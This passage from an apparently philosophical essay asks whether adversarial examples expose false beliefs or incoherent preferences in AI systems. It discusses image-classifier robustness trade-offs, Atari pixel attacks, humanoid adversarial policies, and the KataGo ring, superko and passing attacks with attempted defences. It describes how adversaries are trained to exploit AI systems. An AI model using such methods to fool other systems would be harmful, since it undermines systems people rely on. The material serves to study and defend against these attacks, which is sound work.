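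Still, I give the separation result some weight, because people show that accurate and robust classification is possible for the other 90% or so of attacked images. The remaining problem is learning to do it, much as perfect play in Go exists but nobody knows how to find it.

### Too little data, or the wrong training?

Even when a perfect rule exists, training for robustness can reduce accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0. The only training example involves just the third input, so the learner, which picks the smallest weights that fit, sets the first two to 0. If we add a correctly labelled example in which the first two inputs are both 1, the first two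 weights must add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by 0.5. If the second input's variance is more than three times the first's, the extra example makes the model's predictions worse on average.

With enough examples the learner would find all three weights, so this kind of trade-off should fade as data grows. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less when there were more labelled images. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and a robust model trains on these along with the original labelled images. They proved that this removes the trade-off in their linear setting. On CIFAR-10 it improved both standard and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training set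 size they tried.

Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but began to reduce it as the training set grew. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, and neither experiment comes close to training on unlimited data.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that the shortage of data can be extreme. In their construction, an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each string of +1s and −1s. One extra number also reveals the label, but it is so small that an attack can erase it. An ordinary classifier can read the extra number and always be right, while a robust classifier has to learn the rule. For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses strings of 22 entries, of which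 there are about 4.2 million. The examples therefore cover at most 1.2% of the strings, and the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy stays below 51% on average, although a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.

Real photographs are less extreme but share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. A network trained on that remainder in the ordinary way still classified about 85% of test images correctly. They also tried keeping the 16 strongest directions and the weakest ones, and dropping those in between. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on these images, and robust training only 35%. In their main experiments, each doubling of the training data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical guarantee rules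 out a successful attack.

Other evidence suggests that the tradeoff comes from the training methods. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding it to TRADES training on images of house numbers raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The methods in *Robust Alignment* (2026) also improved both accuracies over the methods they modify. Neither improvement would have been possible if the networks had already reached a necessary limit.

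A theorem in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) also suggests that the unavoidable loss of accuracy is small when the attacker's limit $\epsilon$ is small. For sufficiently flexible classifiers with two classes, the best robust decision boundary lies within a distance of order $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate one, depending on how smooth the latter is. Accuracy could still drop substantially if many inputs lie between the two boundaries.

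The trade-off seems to be necessary for some tasks, but for clean photographs it seems to depend mostly on data and methods. This makes the word "misperception" harder to apply, because a classifier's evidence includes its training set as well as the picture it is classifying. In Prach and Lampert's construction, no learner could have reached a reliably better robust answer from the available examples. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the adversarially trained networks show that a better credence was often attainable.

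### How far the gap has closed

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack and sometimes with stronger attacks. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to about 8/255.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
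| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mixture of an ordinary and a robust network, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The best robust network is about one point less accurate than the ordinary one in the table, compared with almost eight points in 2018. However, it had the large advantage of training on 300 million additional synthetic images. Its natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is 19.97%, so most of its failures under attack are on pictures it would otherwise get right.

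The gap between standard and robust accuracy is larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best result of 78.80% standard and 62.12% robust accuracy, with changes of up to 4/255. The 62.12% may be too high, because the same technique's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under a better attack.

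Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 5.9 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gap comes from better designs and more training data among the ordinary classifiers. When Bunzel compared all the robust ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same or the closest standard design, the average gap was 8.5 points, about half their 17.9-point gap with the best classifier.

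These figures don't establish a fixed trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images. Two of them have almost the same standard accuracy, 75.3% and 75.0%, but robust accuracies of 38.8% and 53.6%. The less robust model could evidently become much more robust with almost no loss of standard accuracy.

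Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale alone will close the rest of the gap. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Matching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, around a billion times what their best network used.

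### Which inputs to prepare for

A designer choosing between an accurate classifier and a robust one has to estimate how often attacks will happen and how much each error will cost. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that someone attacks, and let an error on an attacked input cost $c$ times as much as an ordinary error. The robust classifier is the better choice when

$$q\,c \times (\text{gain in robust accuracy}) \;>\; (1-q) \times (\text{loss in standard accuracy})$$

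In the 900-feature example, with $p = 0.95$ and $c = 1$, the classifier that uses only the strong feature is better if attackers alter more than about 4.9% of inputs. If an error under attack is 50 times as bad as any other error, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

The same calculation gives another measure of progress on CIFAR-10. If all errors count equally, the adversarially trained network of 2018 beats the ordinary network in the table only when attackers alter more than 15% of pictures. For the 2024 network, the threshold is 1.5%. It rises to about 7% when the 2024 network is measured against the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which has a standard accuracy of 99.5%, assuming that classifier gets every altered picture wrong.

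Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will rarely encounter adversarial street signs, so its designer may be tempted to forgo robustness. Bunzel compares the accuracy given up for robustness to an insurance premium, which might be acceptable at two points and too high at ten. Forgoing robustness can be a sensible decision even if the system later fails on an adversarial example.

A hospital that expects to replace its scanners might want a more robust classifier even if nobody ever attacks it. The non-robust features that Mouton and colleagues studied improve accuracy on ordinary medical images, but their tests on damaged images showed that these features are unreliable when image quality changes. Overall accuracy can also be misleading because, as Yang and colleagues note, errors on a rare class hardly affect it, however much they matter to the people concerned.

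The designer builds these judgements into the loss function. Prach and Lampert trained the same network design to 93.2% standard accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. Ordinary training minimizes errors on unaltered inputs, which amounts to setting $q$ to zero. A classifier that fails under attack may therefore be optimal for the objective its designer chose.

This does reintroduce preferences, but they are the designer's. Her estimate of $q$ is a credence, and $c$ reflects her utilities. Her choice of loss doesn't reveal either one separately. Someone who expects attacks on 10% of inputs and weighs all errors equally will make the same choice as someone who expects attacks on 1% and weighs the resulting errors 11 times as heavily as others. Both have consistent preferences. If the classifier then fails more often than she expected, she may have misjudged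 $q$, or she may have accepted a risk that turned out badly.

The designer's preferences can also distort what looks like the classifier's belief. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that uses only the strong feature gives the wrong answer on nearly every unaltered mixed input. A program that treats the classifier's output as a probability will act as if an answer that is almost certainly false had a 0.95 chance of being true. The designer may have wanted this behaviour because errors under attack do great harm, but the harm an error would do is not evidence about what a picture shows.

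She could keep the two separate by letting only $q$ affect the credence. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, a mixed input has a 16% chance of being an altered one, and so of belonging to the strong feature's class. If they alter 10%, the chance is 68%. The program that makes the decision can then apply the costs. An engineer can therefore correct a mistaken estimate of how common attacks are without changing anyone's preferences.

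## Applying the test to game-playing agents: simulated humanoids and Go

An image classifier has no goals, so the preferences in the earlier cases belonged to its designer or to the program that used its output. A game-playing agent chooses actions and is rewarded for winning during training, so we can apply the test to the agent itself. We ask whether the attacker needed to know more than the agent did, and whether a better belief would have prevented the loss.

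### Editing the agent's screen

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the image attack on agents that play Atari video games. Each agent is a neural network that takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chooses an action. The researchers trained agents for four games with three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from the game's score, and then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the action the agent already favoured as the right answer and changed the pixels to push the agent away from it.

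In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the frame would erase a change this small. Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, the most harmful change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. Attacks designed for one agent also worked on agents from other training runs, though less well.

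The attacker knows that the fake ball isn't there, but the agent doesn't. Given the true frame, the same network with the same training objective makes a good move. That points to a false belief, although restoring the whole frame is a coarse way to correct one. When the changes are invisible, nobody can say which object the agent got wrong.

### Winning by lying down

An opponent can also do this kind of damage through its behaviour alone. Gleave and colleagues showed this in simulated sports between two humanoid robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The victims had learned by playing against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, while the adversaries trained for 20 million.

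The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without touching it. This blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. The adversarial goalkeeper in a penalty shootout doesn't stand up either. In sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary kneels in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than a normal opponent.

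Perhaps the runner simply fails against anything unfamiliar. To check, Gleave and colleagues tried blockers that moved at random or went limp. They won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The runner can cope with strange behaviour unless someone has optimised it against that runner. (The penalty shootout is less clear, since random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of those games.)

In the most informative experiment, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left the rest of the input unchanged and used the same adversary as before.

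| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

Masking hurts the runner against a normal blocker, but against the adversary it turns a runner that usually loses into one that wins 99% of the time. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way.

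Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an ideal Bayesian agent, for which free information never has negative value. If $o$ is an observation and $a$ an act, then

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a EU(a \mid o) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_o P(o)\,EU(a \mid o)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act for each observation, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still do the same thing every time. But the inequality uses the agent's own credences. If those are wrong about what an observation implies, looking can make the agent do worse in practice. The runner's reward for reaching the finish line is the same with or without the mask, so the fault is probably in the step from what it observes to what it expects.

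Masking isn't quite the belief-correction test, though, because it gives the runner false information. The masked runner's input places the opponent in a typical starting position when it is really lying on the ground. The normal runner receives the true position and still falls. Its mistake is in its world model, about what the opponent's posture means for its own next step. Masking removes the input that triggers this mistake but doesn't supply the correct belief.

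The attacker also had the kind of foresight that Mahtani says a fair bookie can't have. It could sample the runner's actions without limit, so it learned how the runner would respond to each posture. Both answers therefore suggest misperception, subject to the reservation about the mask.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot and a simulated human who is not allowed to cross the road between them. The human therefore cannot physically interfere with the robot and can affect it only through what the robot observes. In a typical failure, the human learned to loiter around a corner, and the robot froze.

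Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the adversary. When half its training games were against the adversary and half against a normal blocker, the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. They suggest that the original runner relied on something like the non-robust features in images. A newly trained adversary then beat the retrained runner by lying down where the runner would trip over it. The masking result doesn't apply to this attack, which works by physical contact.

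### How KataGo chooses a move

The humanoids play below human level, so their mistakes might only reflect a lack of skill. That explanation doesn't apply to KataGo, whose reasoning is also easier to inspect.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives 6.5 points as compensation for moving second.

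KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations one position at a time. From a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search moves to whichever next position $c$ has the highest score:

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

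Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average win estimate over $c$ and the positions already explored beyond it, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $S$ counts the explored positions from a given point onwards. The second term favours moves that the policy gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. When it reaches a finished game, it uses the actual result instead of an estimate. KataGo then usually plays the move that the search explored most.

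KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its policy learns to imitate the search's choices, and its value learns to predict who wins, so the value works like a credence in winning. KataGo's objective is to win, with a little extra weight on the margin. An observer can read the value separately from the objective, which isn't possible with the humanoids.

Search improves on the network's play but depends on its estimates. If the network wrongly estimates a 99% chance of winning for every position within reach, the average of those estimates is also wrong, and the search has to continue until it reaches positions where the loss is visible on the board.

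### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They trained their adversary, a small network with random initial weights, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. A normal Go program searches as if its opponent would play as well as the program does, so it rejects traps that a good player would avoid. The adversary's search instead samples the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy, so it can plan moves that work only against KataGo.

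The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger opponent whenever it won often enough. By the end, KataGo was searching 131,072 positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

The table gives results for the finished adversary, which searched 600 positions per move.

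| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays roughly like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, but that is enough to show that search alone doesn't solve the problem.

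The adversary builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it, which leaves KataGo with a large ring-shaped group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and tries to capture it, and the result of the game depends on whether it succeeds. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

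The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This is a cycle in who beats whom, as in rock-paper-scissors, rather than a cycle in any player's preferences. All three players can consistently prefer winning to losing.

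Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the project. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have repeated the attack against KataGo and several other programs.

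### Did the attacker know more than KataGo?

Both Go players see the whole board and know the rules, so the attacker has no private information, unlike the seller who knew the part was a fake. His advantage is a better understanding of what follows from the position. Pelrine knew that KataGo's ring could not escape, and he knew from the records that its estimates tended to miss this. KataGo could not use either fact, because its estimates did not reflect them.

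The flaw is in KataGo's beliefs, whether its estimate is only false or also incoherent. One could call the estimate incoherent because the board and the rules logically determine whether the ring can escape, but by that standard every Go player who ever misread a position has incoherent beliefs.

The attack would fail against an opponent who understood the position as well as the attacker did, so it is not a money pump. Anyone who knows the ring is in danger can save it, and Wang and colleagues think even someone with only a few months' experience might find the saving moves.

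### Ninety-nine per cent sure

In the games it loses, KataGo typically mistakenly estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. It then switches to predicting a loss, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less confident and change more slowly.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, which was reasonable given how badly the adversary had opened. The adversary started its doomed-looking group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves at any time until move 189, but it played elsewhere. The game went on for another 109 moves, with no chance of recovery for KataGo.

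The shape of the group seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, without changing the safety of any group or the best next move. KataGo's estimates often changed dramatically. The network's internal activity on the original and altered positions was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. When they made a similar change to a position whose ring was already broken, those channels showed nothing unusual.

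The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version with extra training on ring positions. This links them to the error, but the error may start earlier, because the two versions differ noticeably from about layer 16.

Tseng and colleagues found the same effect in a Go program with a different kind of network. On a small 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning after 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. With the ring intact, the estimate fell to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

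David Wu, who created KataGo, points out that such rings are rare in normal play, so a program that learns from its own games will encounter few of them. He suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and doesn't detect when that information has gone all the way round the ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. His hypothesis fits the evidence well, and it explains the failure as a counting error, without reference to preferences.

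### Correcting the estimate

To use invented numbers, suppose a win is worth 1 to KataGo, a loss 0, and a few extra points of territory 0.01. Defending the ring guarantees a win but gives up the extra points, so it is worth 1. Playing elsewhere is worth 1.01 times KataGo's credence that the ring is safe. At a credence of 0.995, that is about 1.005, so KataGo should play elsewhere, but at 0.05 it is about 0.05, so KataGo should defend. Its preferences are the same in both cases. If it wrongly believes the ring is safe, a sensible preference for a slightly bigger win can lead it to lose the game.

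Extra search makes it possible to run this test on KataGo, because it changes KataGo's estimates but not its objective. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, went back to its last chance to win each one, and had it search the same position for longer. Its preferred move was correct in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. In those eight positions, KataGo would have avoided the mistake with the same objective and a better estimate.

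The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In a sample of games against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to save the game came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves in games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at one million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. The extra search failed to correct KataGo's estimate, so these five results don't show what it would do with a correct one and don't count against the diagnosis.

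We can't infer accurate beliefs from a failed attack, just as we couldn't infer coherent preferences from a failed money pump. At one stage of training, the adversary became worse at beating a weak, early version of KataGo while getting better at beating stronger versions. The weak version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save it. It didn't seem to judge the danger any better than the stronger versions did.

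### Three attempts at a defence

If KataGo loses because it has seen too few rings, showing it more of them should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning only about 6% of games against KataGo playing without search. The goal in these training games was still to win, so this is further evidence that better estimates prevent the loss.

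But when Wang and colleagues continued training against the new KataGo, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose to 47%. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later versions of KataGo that had trained much more on rings, and again found adversaries that won.

They also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo usually quickly learned to beat each adversary, but it rarely stopped losing altogether. After the ninth defence, one more adversary beat it after training with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended program.

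For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached about the level of top professionals, but it lost to the same kind of attack.

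| Program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The rows use different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean KataGo became easier to beat. The defences work well against any fixed adversary. After the developers added positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to 0%.

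The defended programs seem to learn about particular rings rather than rings in general. Changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it can make the position unfamiliar to them, even though a person would find the new attacks much alike and knowing how to beat one is almost enough to beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples where it decides the game.

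The transformer result also rules out the simplest version of Wu's hypothesis, that convolution itself causes the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since a program trained only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore strategies that neither side would use. Their transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger.

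Perfect play in Go would be both the strongest and the most robust, so strength and robustness don't have to trade off as accuracy and robustness do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. In practice the defence did weaken KataGo. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the version with nine rounds of training, which was still far stronger than any human.

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024. They mention a later program, ResTNet, which combines convolution with a transformer. It did better than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable.

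### A gift of two stones

One of the new attacks, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to needlessly give up two stones, predicting that it will capture one in return. Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that the recapture would break this rule. KataGo can't recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives.

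This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, although its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine copied it successfully against KataGo running with almost no search, but failed at 256 visits and above. He thinks the attack needs a delicate balance, in which KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to reach what happens next.

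A swapper with cyclic preferences knows exactly what it is getting, which may not be true of KataGo when it gives away stones for nothing, the behavior in these games that looks most like a money pump. If KataGo's estimate includes a recapture and no danger from the other group, giving up the stones appears to lose nothing, and an agent with consistent preferences can choose either of two moves that seem equally good. The attack works because the adversary exploits the fact that the recapture will be illegal and its own group will live. If KataGo's estimate reflected this, it would keep the stones.

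The error is still odd, because KataGo trained under superko rules and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues note that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu found that older versions of KataGo also misjudge these positions, although the adversary, which had trained against one particular version, rarely beat them.

An engineer could narrow down the fault by changing only the rules. KataGo takes the current rules as input, so it can evaluate the same board with and without superko. If its estimates are the same when the rule decides the game, the network is ignoring the rule. If they differ in the right direction, the fault is more likely to lie in how far ahead it looks.

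### The passing attack

Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained a simpler adversary that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training it took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones across the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead on points.

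Many Go players would say that KataGo had won these games. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, which would take the adversary's scattered stones off the board and give KataGo an easy win. But these games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers can apply without discussion. Under those rules, the scattered stones stay on the board and prevent KataGo from scoring the area around them. So some people suspected that KataGo had played correctly by human standards and lost only because of the scoring rules.

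If KataGo was trying to win under human rules, it had no false belief about the board and did not fail by its own standards. The researchers would have scored it on a goal it did not have. Neither part of the test would apply, because both require the agent to have failed by its own preferences.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing under the rules it had been set to use. It was trained on many rule sets, but this one was at least as common as any other, and the network receives the rules as input. KataGo does have optional features that make it pass more like a human, but the researchers had switched them off.

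KataGo's estimates support the reply. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its final move it always gave itself more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and on average it expected to win by 134.5 points, when it was actually one pass away from losing by about 86. Its network had been trained to predict the result under the rules given in its input, and under those rules its prediction was badly wrong. The adversary's network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so it was possible for a network to learn to predict them.

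How KataGo plays with search is the best evidence of its objective. When its search reaches a finished game, it uses the official score, here Tromp-Taylor. The attack no longer worked when KataGo used at least 32 visits, even though the rules and settings were the same. A program whose objective was to win under human rules would have had no reason to stop passing, so I think the passing attack is a case of false belief about how the game would be scored. The critics are right that the mistake would hardly matter to a person who wanted a normal game of Go.

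The researchers' fix for this attack created a new weakness that is neither a false belief nor an inconsistent preference. They stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside completely secure territory. This defeated the passing attack in all 1,600 test games. But Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. In one such position, the normal KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play, loses its stones, and ends up 25.5 points behind.

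One of Wang and colleagues' adversaries learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly. The adversary needs no knowledge that KataGo lacks, and a better estimate would not help a program that isn't allowed to pass. The answer to both questions is therefore no, but as with the robbery victim, this doesn't show inconsistent preferences, because the patched KataGo had no way to refuse.

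## Checking whether unequal verdicts on near-identical inputs are inconsistent

Swapping one stone can reverse a Go program's estimate of who is winning, and a change too small to see can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. So far both have counted as errors about the world. But one could also say that a system contradicts itself when it gives such different verdicts on nearly identical inputs, whichever verdict is right.

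In the 1926 essay that introduced Dutch books, Frank Ramsey wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which he called absurd. Armendt calls this flaw divided-mind inconsistency, meaning that a person evaluates the same thing in two different ways at once and both evaluations guide their choices. A bettor who notices can sell that person the thing at their higher price and buy it back at their lower one.

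The panda seems to fit this description. Suppose a system uses the classifier to price bets, and its credence in "panda" is 0.9 for the original picture and 0.05 for the altered copy. A trader sells the system a bet on the original for 0.9 and buys one on the copy for 0.05. Each bet pays 1 if its picture shows a panda. Both pictures show the same animal, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 0.85. Unlike the seller of the fake part, who had to know it was a fake, this trader doesn't need to know what the animal is.

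He does need to know that one picture is an edited copy of the other. An ordinary classifier takes one picture at a time, so it cannot receive this information. A system that had the information and kept both prices would have inconsistent beliefs.

### What makes two pictures the same option?

Armendt's account applies only if the two options really are the same, since there is nothing irrational about paying more for one thing than for a different thing. To a person, the panda and its copy are the same picture. To the classifier they are different lists of numbers, and its outputs are credences that depend on those lists:

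$$P(\text{panda} \mid x) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{panda} \mid x+\delta) = 0.05$$

The laws of probability allow different credences on different evidence. A judge might give a suspect's guilt a credence of 0.9 after hearing one witness but 0.05 after hearing another instead, and an onlooker who couldn't hear the testimony might see no difference between the two hearings. The retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that altered pixels often carry real information about the label. When they do, the classifier, like the judge, has different evidence in each case, even if people, like the onlooker, see no difference.

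A useful classifier must give different labels to some near-identical pictures. If each step can change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, at most 32 steps turn any photograph of a panda into any photograph of a gibbon. A classifier that never changed its label from one step to the next would therefore give every picture the same label. Credences can change gradually, so one might still object to a drop from 0.9 to 0.05 in a single step. But to object that the altered picture doesn't support a credence of 0.05 is to accuse the classifier of misperception, not inconsistency.

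The charge of inconsistency is stronger when the perturbation carries no information, like those Nakkiran built, because the classifier's credence then depends on something irrelevant. But credences can depend on something irrelevant and still be coherent. A gambler who gives a horse better odds on Tuesdays is inconsistent only if he also accepts that the day makes no difference.

A classifier's training can supply something like that second commitment. Engineers often train networks on randomly cropped and flipped copies of a picture under its original label, which treats these changes as irrelevant to the label. Crawford and colleagues found that such changes usually undo Nakkiran's perturbations. So the network gave different labels to a perturbed picture and its cropped or flipped copy, even though its training had treated such copies as having the same label. This is probably as close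 as an ordinary image classifier comes to Armendt's inconsistency.

Even here the conflict is between credences. A bet that pays 1 if a claim is true is worth the credence in that claim times the utility of 1. That utility is the same for both pictures, so the prices of the two bets can differ only if the credences do. By contrast, a shopper who knows that "90% lean" and "10% fat" describe the same mince but pays more for the first has consistent beliefs about the meat but conflicting valuations of it.

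The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that credences lead to a sure loss only when combined with a rule for turning them into prices. Strictly speaking, then, a Dutch book reveals a fault in the combination. With the usual rule, though, correcting the credences is enough to remove the loss.

### Two wordings of one claim

Inconsistency is clearer in language. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.9 that a bridge will open before June, and 0.3 that it will open no later than 31 May. A trader sells the system a bet on the first wording and buys a bet from it on the second, each at the system's own price.

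| Trader's gains and losses | Bridge opens in time | Bridge opens late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells the first bet | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Buys the second bet | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pays out on the first bet | −1 | 0 |
| Collects on the second bet | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The trader knows nothing about the bridge that the system doesn't. Anyone with a calendar can see that the two sentences mean the same thing. The system would avoid the loss by giving both wordings the same credence, even a very inaccurate one. The fault is therefore incoherent belief, as it was for the bettor with credences of 0.7 and 0.5.

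The case would be weaker if it took expert knowledge to see that the wordings were equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses someone who is not fully confident in Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard that it has been proved. If the laws of probability require certainty about every necessary truth, this person is incoherent, although they may have evaluated the theorem only once. A bettor who exploited them would know mathematics that they didn't. KataGo's misjudged rings are more like this case than the bridge.

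Real language models do assign different probabilities to the same claim when it is reworded. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared gpt-4o-mini's forecasts for news questions with those for paraphrases of the same questions. The guaranteed profit from betting against the mismatched forecasts averaged 0.013, and 27% of the comparisons failed the test. After four rounds of adjusting the forecasts to agree with paraphrases, the failure rate was 3%.

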